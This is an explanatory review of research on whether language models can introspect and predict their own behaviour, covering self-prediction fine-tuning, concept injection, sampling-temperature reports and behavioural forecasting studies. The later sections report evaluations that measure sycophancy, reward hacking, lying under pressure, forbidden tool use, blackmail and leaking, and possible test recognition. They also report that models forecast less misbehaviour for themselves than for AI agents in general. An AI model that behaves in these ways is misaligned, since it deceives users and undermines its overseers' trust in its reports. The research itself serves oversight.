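# How accurately language models predict and describe themselves, from one generation to the next

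## What it means for a model to know itself, and how that is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can describe themselves. A model asked whether it would stand by a correct answer under pressure, or how it came to write a line of verse, will reply confidently. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own states, abilities or behaviour, whether or not it is accurate. Since about 2022, researchers have been checking self-reports against what the models then do and against measurements of their internal workings. Accurate self-reports would help with oversight, because developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet and would learn something about the rest from the reports.

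A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations, which depend on the text. The weights determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's, and they change only during training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example answers and feedback that favours some answers over others. Fine-tuning is a further, narrower round of training on a model that already works. Researchers use it to give a model a new habit or to train it on questions about itself.

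When a model's self-report is true, the model may be repeating something from its training text, inferring it from the conversation so far, or drawing on its activations at that moment. Much of the disagreement in this field is about how to tell these cases apart.

### Four things a model might know about itself

The narrowest form of self-knowledge is a model's ability to predict its own next answer. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asks several models questions such as what the second character of their output would be if they were asked to complete a sentence beginning "Early in 1931, the". The researchers then give the model the same sentence in a separate conversation and compare its prediction with what it writes. In their example, the model wrote "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct prediction was "i". They ask for a property of the output because a model could answer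 a request for the output itself by just completing the sentence, without predicting its own behavior. Scores on these self-predictions need a baseline, because a model that continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time will score 80% on "odd or even?" by always replying "even".

A model can also be asked to predict a broader tendency, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer to an astronomy question if the user insisted it was wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often each model did this in each subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and correlated the measured rates with the model's forecasts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour. A model that forecasts the same rate for every subject scores zero, even if that rate is about right on average, because it has not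 identified the subjects where it is more likely to give way.

A model's reports about its present internal states are harder to score, because there is no later behaviour to check them against. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, solved this problem by creating the state. Lindsey added the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations, a method called concept injection, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The experimenter knows which concept was injected, so the answer can be checked. Trials with no injection are essential, because otherwise a model that always claims to notice something would seem to be detecting the injections.

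Models can also be asked about the limits of their knowledge and skill, such as whether they are good at multiplying three-digit numbers. Anyone can check the answer by giving the model such problems, but Binder and colleagues use this example to show that a correct answer may not involve introspection. If the model received a lot of negative feedback on these problems during training, another model with the same training records could reach the same conclusion. Without that feedback, the answer might be introspective. Similarly, when models declined short factual questions in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), they mostly cited their own ignorance, and the paper does not treat this as evidence of introspection. That seems right, because post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" as a polite convention.

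### Why a fluent answer proves little

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included having "read the poem aloud several times", which the model has no means of doing. The other steps are what a human poet might report, and Comșa and Shanahan judge the account most likely a complete fabrication. Pretraining text contains many human descriptions of thinking and feeling, which Lindsey likens to a playbook for acting introspective. A model that predicts text well will reproduce the form of these descriptions whether or not anything in its own processing corresponds to them.

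People's accounts of themselves are not especially trustworthy either. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused those choices.

An accurate self-report is not enough to show that a model knows itself. A model may truthfully write that it is a transformer (the standard design for language models) or that it is GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, but it could have learned either fact from its training or from instructions at the top of the conversation. Researchers therefore require more of a self-report than accuracy, but they have not agreed on what else to require.

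### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model as introspectively aware of part of its internal state when its description of that state meets four conditions. The first is accuracy, which the commentary on the elephant poem lacks. The second is grounding: the description must causally depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. "I am a transformer" fails this condition, since the model would write it without inspecting its own design. Concept injection directly tests grounding, because the experimenter changes the state and checks whether the report changes with it.

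The third condition, internality, is that the state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already produced. In one of Lindsey's examples, a user has jailbroken a model, that is, talked it out of its safety training, and the model works this out from the odd replies it gave earlier in the conversation. That may be useful, but it fails the condition, because anyone with the transcript could do the same. One way to enforce the condition is to look only at the first token of the answer, before the model has any output of its own to read, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does.

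The fourth, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to establish. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The question leads the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation leads it to add "love". The sentence is true and has an internal cause, but the model may not have registered the state before producing the word. Lindsey requires the report to derive from an internal representation of the state as a state, something like "a thought about love". To test for this, Lindsey asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, since a tendency to write "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that the experiments do not demonstrate such representations.

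### A worked case: sampling temperature

A model does not choose its next token outright. It gives every possible token a score $z_i$, and a separate step turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The sampling temperature $T$ sets how random the draw is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the first comes up about 88% of the time at temperature $T = 0.5$ and about 66% at $T = 1.5$. Prose is predictable at low temperatures, but unlikely words become more common as the temperature rises, and the text eventually turns into nonsense. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature at that time, so the model cannot learn it from training.

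Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature for that reason, and also because nothing in human life resembles it, so a correct report could hardly be an imitation of human introspection. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on it, and say whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and concluded LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded HIGH. These transcripts were illustrations. Comșa and Shanahan did not measure accuracy, and they noted that the model was not always right. Under their deliberately "lightweight" definition, a self-report counts as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the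 report. Here, the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model judges the temperature from that style.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that the definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, the man can correctly report that he has a fever. His fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues require introspection to involve privileged access, meaning that it must yield information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation.

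In the first of two tests of the temperature case, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Each model then judged its own temperature. The answers depended mostly on the style requested. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real setting.

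The second study was a cross-model control. For sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, Song and colleagues compared a model's judgment of its own sentence with that of a different model that saw only the request and the sentence. The model that wrote the sentence had no advantage. But neither model did better than chance, probably because two of the three kinds of request had fixed the style in advance, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the first study. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, which is more than Song and colleagues found.

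Temperature is awkward for a model to introspect on because it acts on the scores after the last layer, so it does not affect the activations until a sampled token comes back in as input. The Gemini transcripts therefore could not meet Lindsey's internality condition. A model could still have an advantage over an outsider if it registered that it had rated the words it just produced as improbable. The comparison could have revealed such an advantage, but none appeared.

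### Who the outsider is, and whether privileged access is enough

Aoki and colleagues illustrate privileged access with hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people must go by your face or your words. For models, papers differ in how strong they make the outside observer. Aoki and colleagues use an observer who has only the model's input and output text. Binder and colleagues use a second model, ideally a more capable one, trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues allow any method that uses no more computation than the model does. A model can pass the test against one of these observers and fail it against another. For instance, an observer can estimate a model's habits quite well from thousands of sampled choices, but not from a single transcript.

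Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but argue that it is not sufficient. Every computation in a language model uses its activations, including labelling a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of another of the model's representations, with content such as "I produced that answer by guessing". They compare this to the difference between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions.

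Their clearest example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation pattern passes a threshold. If tampering reliably makes the pattern larger, the rule gives accurate reports through an internal causal path that a reader of the conversation could not follow. But in their sense the rule monitors nothing, just as the metal strip in a thermostat monitors nothing when it bends with the heat. Self-prediction can also be accurate without monitoring. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might succeed by self-simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then reading off the second character. An outsider cannot do that, so the access is privileged, but Singh and colleagues do not consider it second-order.

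They admit that nobody can yet test their standard directly, in part because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They list signs that would help show a model meets it. The signal should respond to other relevant kinds of abnormality, the model should use the signal (to hedge an answer, say), and the signal should be separable from whatever cue triggers it. Their experiments, which use prompts to imitate the effect of an injection, test something weaker.

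Part of this dispute is about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues target the strong claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states. They grant that an inferential notion, in which one knows oneself by the same reasoning one applies to others, is easier to satisfy. Comșa and Shanahan classify their own definition as inferential. A workable definition for interpreting experiments lies between the two and counts a self-report as introspection if it is accurate and depends on the model's internal states, not only on text that others could read. This definition keeps grounding and privileged access and treats second-order computation as a separate question. It also fits the practical interest in self-reports, because one that any outside evaluator could match saves no work.

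### What a claim of a trend needs

Studies reach different conclusions even on privileged access alone. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as reasoning over a model's own policy, the way it responds to inputs, and finds privileged access in frontier models, while *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. The studies use different models and tests, so it is hard to say whether self-knowledge is improving.

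To show that models' self-knowledge is improving, researchers must first use the same test throughout, because the setting can change the results greatly. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, at one of nine numbered sentences and asked it which sentence had changed. The base model, before any post-training, was right 37.7% of the time when they disturbed layer 6 and 89.6% when they disturbed layer 0 at the same strength, against a chance level of 11.1%. If one group had tested an older model at layer 6 and another had tested a newer model at layer 0, the difference would have looked like a large advance. Rubin and colleagues kept the setting the same across successive pretraining checkpoints, but they warn that a disturbance scaled to a model's typical activations may still not disrupt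 each checkpoint equally.

Comparing generations also requires several successive models, preferably from one developer's line, which are not always available. When Song and colleagues set out to repeat the elephant experiment in June 2025, Google no longer offered Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 through its developer API, so they had to use other models. Post-training complicates the comparison too. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants with the same pretraining but trained against refusals did better. A higher score in a newer release may therefore reflect greater willingness to answer.

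Finally, the test needs a control for general knowledge about AI. Newer models have probably read far more about how chatbots behave, including studies of their tendency to give way to users, so they could forecast their own behaviour better without knowing anything particular to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar control for this by asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and by checking whether other models' answers about themselves predict the model just as well. Only accuracy above both baselines counts as self-knowledge. The control is most informative where models differ from one another. Models nearly all agree on which exam subjects are hard, which leaves little for a model to know about itself in particular, so failing to beat the baselines there is only weak evidence that it cannot know itself.

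## Predicting its own answers better than another model can

The first tests of self-prediction had no outside model for comparison. In 2024 Rudolf Laine, Owain Evans and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Two of the tests ask for self-predictions, and Lindsey summarises the results. In one, models had to predict their output in reply to a hypothetical prompt, and several, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well. In the other, models read scenarios in which two decision rules applied equally well and had to predict which one they would use. Every model scored only marginally above chance on this second test.

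A model can predict its own outputs well without any information specific to itself. Most capable models would complete "The capital of France is" with the same word, so any of them could predict another's answer. When two rules fit a scenario equally well, general knowledge doesn't determine which one will be followed, so the model needs information about its own habits. This plausibly explains the gap between the two tasks, but confirming it requires testing a second model on the same predictions.

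### One question in two forms

Binder, Evans and colleagues made that comparison with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. Each of their questions has two forms. The direct form might ask "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal?" The hypothetical form, in a separate conversation, begins "Suppose you were asked the following", repeats the question and ends "What would be the 2nd character of your response?" A model that answers the direct question with "Mongolia" should answer the hypothetical one with "o".

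Binder and colleagues asked the direct questions at temperature 0, where a model's answer is nearly fixed. They required an immediate reply to the hypothetical question, so the model could not write down a country and then read off the second letter. In other questions, the model had to predict whether its number would be even, whether its multiple-choice answer would be B or D, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

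Models were bad at predicting their own answers before any special training. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about the score it would get by always giving the most common answer for that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 questions about its own answers, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%. They trained on six datasets and tested on six others, so a model might train on Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries, then be tested on lists of animals and unfinished stories. The properties it had to predict (second character, even or odd, and so on) were the same in training and testing. The improvement therefore shows that the skill carries over to new subject matter, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of question.

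Some of that gain probably comes from the models answering more often. Before training, they refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted refusals as wrong predictions. After training, the models almost always answered. It is hard to say how much of the 17-point rise comes from fewer refusals and how much from better self-prediction.

### Training an outsider on the same record

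Even a real gain does not show where the knowledge came from. The 30,000 examples might teach a model that the countries it names often have "o" as their second letter, and another model could learn that from the same examples. So Binder and colleagues gave the examples to a second model, M2, as well as to M1, the model that predicts itself. When M1 is Llama, for instance, M2 is GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's answers.

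Self-prediction training slightly changes how a model answers direct questions, which, as Blandfort and Pawar later pointed out, can make its self-knowledge look better than it is. Binder and colleagues allowed for this by recording Llama's answers after Llama's own training, so that GPT-4o learned from the same behaviour on which they would score it. If Llama were relying only on what the examples teach, GPT-4o should do as well, or better, since it is the more capable model. It did much worse:

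| Target model | Accuracy predicting itself | Outside model | Outside model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | GPT-4o | 36.2% |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted themselves better than the other could, so a general difference in skill cannot explain the result. GPT-3.5 led by only 0.8 points. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 is too weak to work out its answer and then work out a property of that answer, as the task requires.

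When Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 and levelled off at 35.2%, so a shortage of examples does not seem to explain why outside models did worse. They also considered whether M1 had memorised facts about itself in earlier training, and argue that it had not, because the models predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. But many of those early failures were refusals, which weakens the argument.

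Self-prediction training also improved calibration, which is harder to explain by the training examples. Suppose a model that has to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" in 70% of its forecasts. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1 and measured the average gap between forecast and actual frequencies. For Llama on this task, the gap was 23.0 points without training, 8.7 after self-prediction training and 21.3 after cross-prediction training. The training examples recorded only the most likely answer, not how often the runner-up occurred. The self-trained model must have got that information elsewhere, most likely from the same computation that produces its answers. However, Llama had a clear calibration advantage only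 for first words and second characters, and none for ethical choices or multiple-choice options.

### Changing the model afterwards

If M1 had learned a fixed set of facts about itself, its predictions should go out of date when its behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the self-trained GPT-4o and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 direct answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among the new examples. This also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, and the researchers asked it to predict its answers to those prompts.

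On the prompts where its answer had changed, the altered GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had changed along with its behaviour, although it had not been trained on any predictions about its new behaviour. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. Fine-tuning can also make a model more repetitive, and hence easier to predict, so Binder and colleagues rebalanced the test prompts until guessing the most common answer would be right equally often before and after the change. The altered model still predicted its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour.

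The skill is fragile, however. The researchers stopped at 1,000 examples because training on more made the models lose the ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction questions would reduce this forgetting, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple.

### Where the advantage disappears

The successes all involve short answers or the first few characters of longer ones. When Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether a film review they would write would be positive, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o failed even when predicting the third word of its own output. One would expect this pattern from self-simulation, because a model that must reply immediately may be able to compute one word internally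 and inspect it, but cannot compute a 500-word story that way.

The more worrying failure is in predicting behaviour that developers would want to know about. Binder and colleagues asked Llama whether it would change its answer if the user followed up with "Are you sure?" After self-prediction training, Llama was right 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. But GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's stated opinion would sway them.

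Self-prediction training did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. GPT-4o's overall SAD score was 0.47 before training and 0.48 after, while a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. The exception was SAD's token-prediction task, which closely resembles the training; the score there rose from 0.26 to 0.41. Binder and colleagues also saw no clear improvement on tests of whether a model can coordinate with copies of itself, hide messages in text or deliberately underperform. They acknowledge that the skill has no practical use so far, since anyone who wants to know how a model would complete a short prompt can run the model.

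### Is a model just most similar to itself?

Even where the advantage holds up, it might not come from looking inward. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests that it could come from similarity between models. Models resemble one another to different degrees, depending on their training data, design and size, and a model's judgments should match the behaviour of similar models better than that of dissimilar ones. Llama could therefore beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama simply because GPT-4o is a different kind of model. On this view, the right comparison is with a model nearly identical to Llama.

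Song and colleagues tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Some of the OLMo models were as close to twins as models get, differing only in the random numbers from which their training started. The researchers did no fine-tuning. Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, so that one sentence is correct English and the other is not. For each pair they measured a model's preference directly, from the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences:

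$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Then they asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and computed a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of the two possible replies. They averaged over both orders of the sentences, since models can favour whichever option comes first. If models can introspect on their knowledge of language, a model's ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches a twin's ΔDirect.

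On the 294 pairs where at least some models disagreed, Song and colleagues found that a model's stated judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a twin, of a version with different post-training, or of another model in the same family. The correlation with its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. It was significantly lower only with unrelated models, by 0.03. Song and colleagues also controlled for similarity, measured as the correlation between two models' ΔDirect scores. More similar models predicted each other better, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. If anything, it matched itself less well than its similarity implied.

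In the second experiment, models judged which of two words better continues a text. The texts were Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Nonsense has no correct continuation, so a model's judgments and probabilities cannot agree there just because both track the truth. Song and colleagues again found no advantage for a model predicting itself on any of the four kinds of text, even when they looked only at the largest models.

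This result weakens Binder and colleagues' conclusion less than the paper's title suggests. Both teams found little self-knowledge in models without special training. They also asked different kinds of questions. Binder and colleagues asked models about their own answers, whereas "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, which a model could answer from what it has read about grammar without using its own probabilities. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models in another setting might show introspection.

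The two explanations are also hard to separate by looking for an extra boost. A model that simulated its own answer would predict its twin well too, because the twin would mostly give the same answer. The 0.03 gap to unrelated models is more informative, since a model that read off its own preferences should have a larger lead over a model with different ones. So the study is good evidence that untrained models' judgments about grammar depend little on their own probabilities, but weak evidence about models trained to predict themselves.

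Song and colleagues are right that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity, beyond giving both models the same fine-tuning data. The table above provides a partial check. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same developer, yet GPT-4o trailed GPT-4 by 13 points in predicting GPT-4's answers. A proper check would use a model nearly identical to M1 as M2 and measure how much of M1's lead remains.

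Lindsey accepts that the lead is real but interprets it narrowly. He thinks models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, the concepts through which it processes any text. Llama can use its own abstractions, while GPT-4o has to infer their effects from examples. He argues that this does not show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes anything. He would call the ability self-modelling or self-simulation and keep "introspection" for access to internal states, because a statement such as "if you asked me X, I would say Y" reports a fact about the model rather than a state it is in. The trained models' predictions of short answers count as introspection under the looser working definition adopted earlier, because another model given 30,000 records of the same behaviour could not match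 them. Llama's forecasts about "Are you sure?" do not meet that definition.

### Repetitions on newer models

Later studies have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the cross-training test with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which judged claims about how they would behave if a prompt changed. Training helped a lot, but each model then predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models explaining their own behaviour. A stronger Qwen model explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did have an advantage on their own behaviour in one task.

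*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found contrary evidence on a related measure, which is how much an explanation of a model's answer helps a separate predictor forecast that model's behaviour. For every family in the study, explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of the benefit may come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering and that the other models never saw. But the Gemma 3 models, the only ones in the study that do not reason this way, also had a significant advantage. Since the outside explanations all came from other families, the advantage could still be due to the similarity between the explaining model and the model being predicted.

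Model size may explain part of the disagreement. The clearest failures come from models with around 8 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in the original experiment either. The kind of question probably matters more. To say whether a changed prompt would change its answer, a model has to work out two answers and compare them. It would have to do much the same for "Are you sure?", where Binder and colleagues' large models had no advantage. If self-simulation is the mechanism, the advantage should be limited to what a model can compute in one step, and the cross-training results so far mostly fit that.

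*Me, Myself, and π* comes closest to repeating the experiment on recent commercial models, but it uses a weaker test. It involved no fine-tuning, so the outside models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the similarity explanation would also account for this. One of the tasks asks for the first, second or third word of the model's own answer, and a model can get the first word right by starting to answer. Binder and colleagues' first-word questions have the same weakness.

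Another of its experiments used ethical dilemmas. GPT-5.2 first gave an immediate judgment, then predicted what it would conclude after reasoning at length. The prediction was closer to its eventual judgment than the immediate one was. This is more interesting than predicting a second letter, because the eventual judgment depends on a long chain of reasoning. But no other model was asked to make the same prediction, so the experiment does not show that GPT-5.2 could predict itself better than another model could.

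Nobody appears to have run the full cross-training experiment on a series of successive releases since GPT-4o. In Binder and colleagues' data, the advantage was 0.8 points for GPT-3.5 and about 13 for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though the outside models differed. *Me, Myself, and π* includes three generations of Google's Gemini Flash, whose scores don't rise steadily either. Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3 Flash scored 47.8%, 56.0% and 42.6% on predicting a word of their own answers, and 61.4%, 57.3% and 64.0% on the dilemmas, where the ranking reversed. These scores aren't adjusted for how predictable each model's answers were to begin with, so a model that opens most replies with the same few words would seem to know itself better.

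## Predicting its own behaviour across many situations

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know, more than its next word, how often it will give way to a user who is wrong or lie when its instructions push it to, and in which circumstances. These are rates over many situations, so a model cannot find one by computing a single answer internally. In a September 2026 study, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can forecast such rates, using nine evaluations, 15 forecasting methods and 12 model entries from six labs. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with and without reasoning before answering.

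### From a behaviour to a score

The sycophancy evaluation uses 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each subject, the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on another option. In a separate conversation, they describe this situation and ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, which scores zero. When the researchers showed Llama the exact questions from the test and asked for a forecast on each, the correlation was 0.20. Averaging the rates at which the other models gave way, without asking Llama anything, produced a correlation of 0.37.

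Two more evaluations use the same exam. One measures accuracy, and the other measures a form of reward hacking by offering more points for an option the model believes is wrong and counting how often the model picks it. Four others cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, lying under pressure from the system prompt, use of forbidden tools under escalating pressure, and blackmail, leaking or worse in fictional scenarios. The last two have the model act as an airline booking agent and count how often it breaks the airline's policy and how often it transfers the customer to a human.

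Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording and other settings on one part of the data, wrote down 13 expected results, and scored the rest of the data once. Nine results came out as expected, one partly did, and three did not.

### How much there is to know

Measured rates are noisy. A model that drops 3 of 15 correct answers might drop 5 of the next 15, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach, called the noise ceiling. They left out any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, the point at which measurement error outweighs the signal. Without this step, a low correlation could mean either that the model predicts its own behaviour poorly or that the measured rates were too noisy to predict.

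To estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to one model, Blandfort and Pawar take the correlation between its rates and the average rates of the other models, $r_{\text{pool}}$, and compare it with the noise ceiling $c$:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

If the ceiling is 0.9 and the other models' average reaches 0.6, the share is $1 - (0.6/0.9)^2$, or about 56%. The study's estimates range from about 4% for exam accuracy to about 97% for breaking airline policy, with 10% for reward hacking, 62% for forbidden tools and 76% for demographic bias in between. These are upper limits, because some of the remaining variation may be quirks that no model could report. They also depend on which models are in the pool.

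The evaluations with the largest model-specific share are not always the best measured. The airline tests have only seven scored conditions per model, so any single correlation there is rough. Demographic bias is probably the most useful case because it has both a large model-specific share and 33 conditions. Plain self-reports scored -0.11 on average there.

### More information helps, whoever the question is about

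The researchers varied how much they told the model and, separately, whose behaviour they asked it to predict. The scores below are averages over every scored combination of model and evaluation.

| Information given | Who forecasts, and about whom | Correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
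| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
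| None | Average of the other models' measured rates | +0.53 |

Models forecast their own behaviour clearly better when they have more information. Even with the exact questions, the typical forecast captured only 27% of what the noise ceiling allowed, and outsiders did as well as or better than the model in every comparison.

Sonnet 4's lead when given the same history might only mean that it is a better forecaster. To rule this out, the researchers had each of the six small models read every small model's record and forecast the rest of that model's behaviour. The models scored 0.24 on their own records and 0.25 on those of others. So the useful information was in the record, and having produced the behaviour did not help a model interpret it.

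Another worry is that a model asked about AI agents in general might answer by imagining itself. In an extra experiment, Blandfort and Pawar removed the word "you" from all the text around the test questions. Questions about the model itself then scored 0.37 and questions about a typical assistant 0.38. This doesn't fully settle the matter, since the test questions still addressed the model directly. In another check, models saw exam questions and predicted how a named rival would do. Their predictions fitted their own accuracy (0.28) better than the rival's (0.21), so they seem to have partly simulated themselves when forecasting others. However, this result came from the development data, where models also seemed to have an advantage in forecasting their own exam accuracy, and that advantage shrank to almost nothing on the final test.

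The +0.35 for other models' answers makes the evidence against self-knowledge look stronger than it is, because averaging several forecasts cancels out individual mistakes. A fairer comparison is to score each model's answers against its own behaviour and against each other model's behaviour. With the exact questions, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. This advantage of 0.02 is very small, and it was about the same with the questions about AI agents in general.

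One result is weak evidence that models know something particular to themselves. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, forecasts made from the exact questions still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the models' actual behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly on demographic bias and sycophancy. This correlation would also appear if a model read the questions well in a way that the other models happened not to. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the forecaster saw only the opening of a long interaction, so poor scores there may reflect the difficulty of forecasting the rest.

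### Frontier models against smaller ones

The study compares models of different capability in mid-2026, not successive releases of one product line. On the four evaluations that all the models could take meaningfully, the frontier models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the small models', with a 95% interval from -0.12 to +0.17. With the exact questions, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the small models 0.32. The frontier models' forecasts fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own behaviour. Switching on reasoning improved forecasts about AI agents in general as well as forecasts about the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the observed gains come from a better theory of how AI assistants behave.

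This null result doesn't show that the two groups are equal. Before the final test, the researchers decided to treat an advantage of up to 0.05 as negligible. To claim that frontier models have no meaningful advantage, they needed the top of the interval to fall below 0.05, but it reached 0.17. That is several times the +0.04 that self-reports score overall, so the data can't exclude a real gain. The researchers therefore weakened their claim.

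Comparing the twelve entries individually is also inconclusive. Entries with higher exam accuracy tended to give better plain self-reports (correlation 0.48, p ≈ 0.12), and Blandfort and Pawar say this is the only result where a trend might emerge with more models. But six of the entries are three models counted twice, so there is less independent evidence than twelve separate models would provide. When models saw the exact questions, the correlation with exam accuracy was close to zero (0.04).

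The comparison also leaves out most of the behaviour that matters for safety. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never blackmailed, leaked or did anything similar in 20 samples of each of the 24 fictional conditions, so there was no variation to predict. They may have good dispositions, or they may have recognised the tests, but the study can't show which.

### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself changed the level of its forecasts but did not make them track its behaviour any better. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, forecasts were lower for "you" than for AI agents in general, by 15 points when made from a description and by 9 points when made from the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking about "you" raised the forecasts made from a description by 7 points. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results,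 so it describes the data and does not confirm an earlier prediction.

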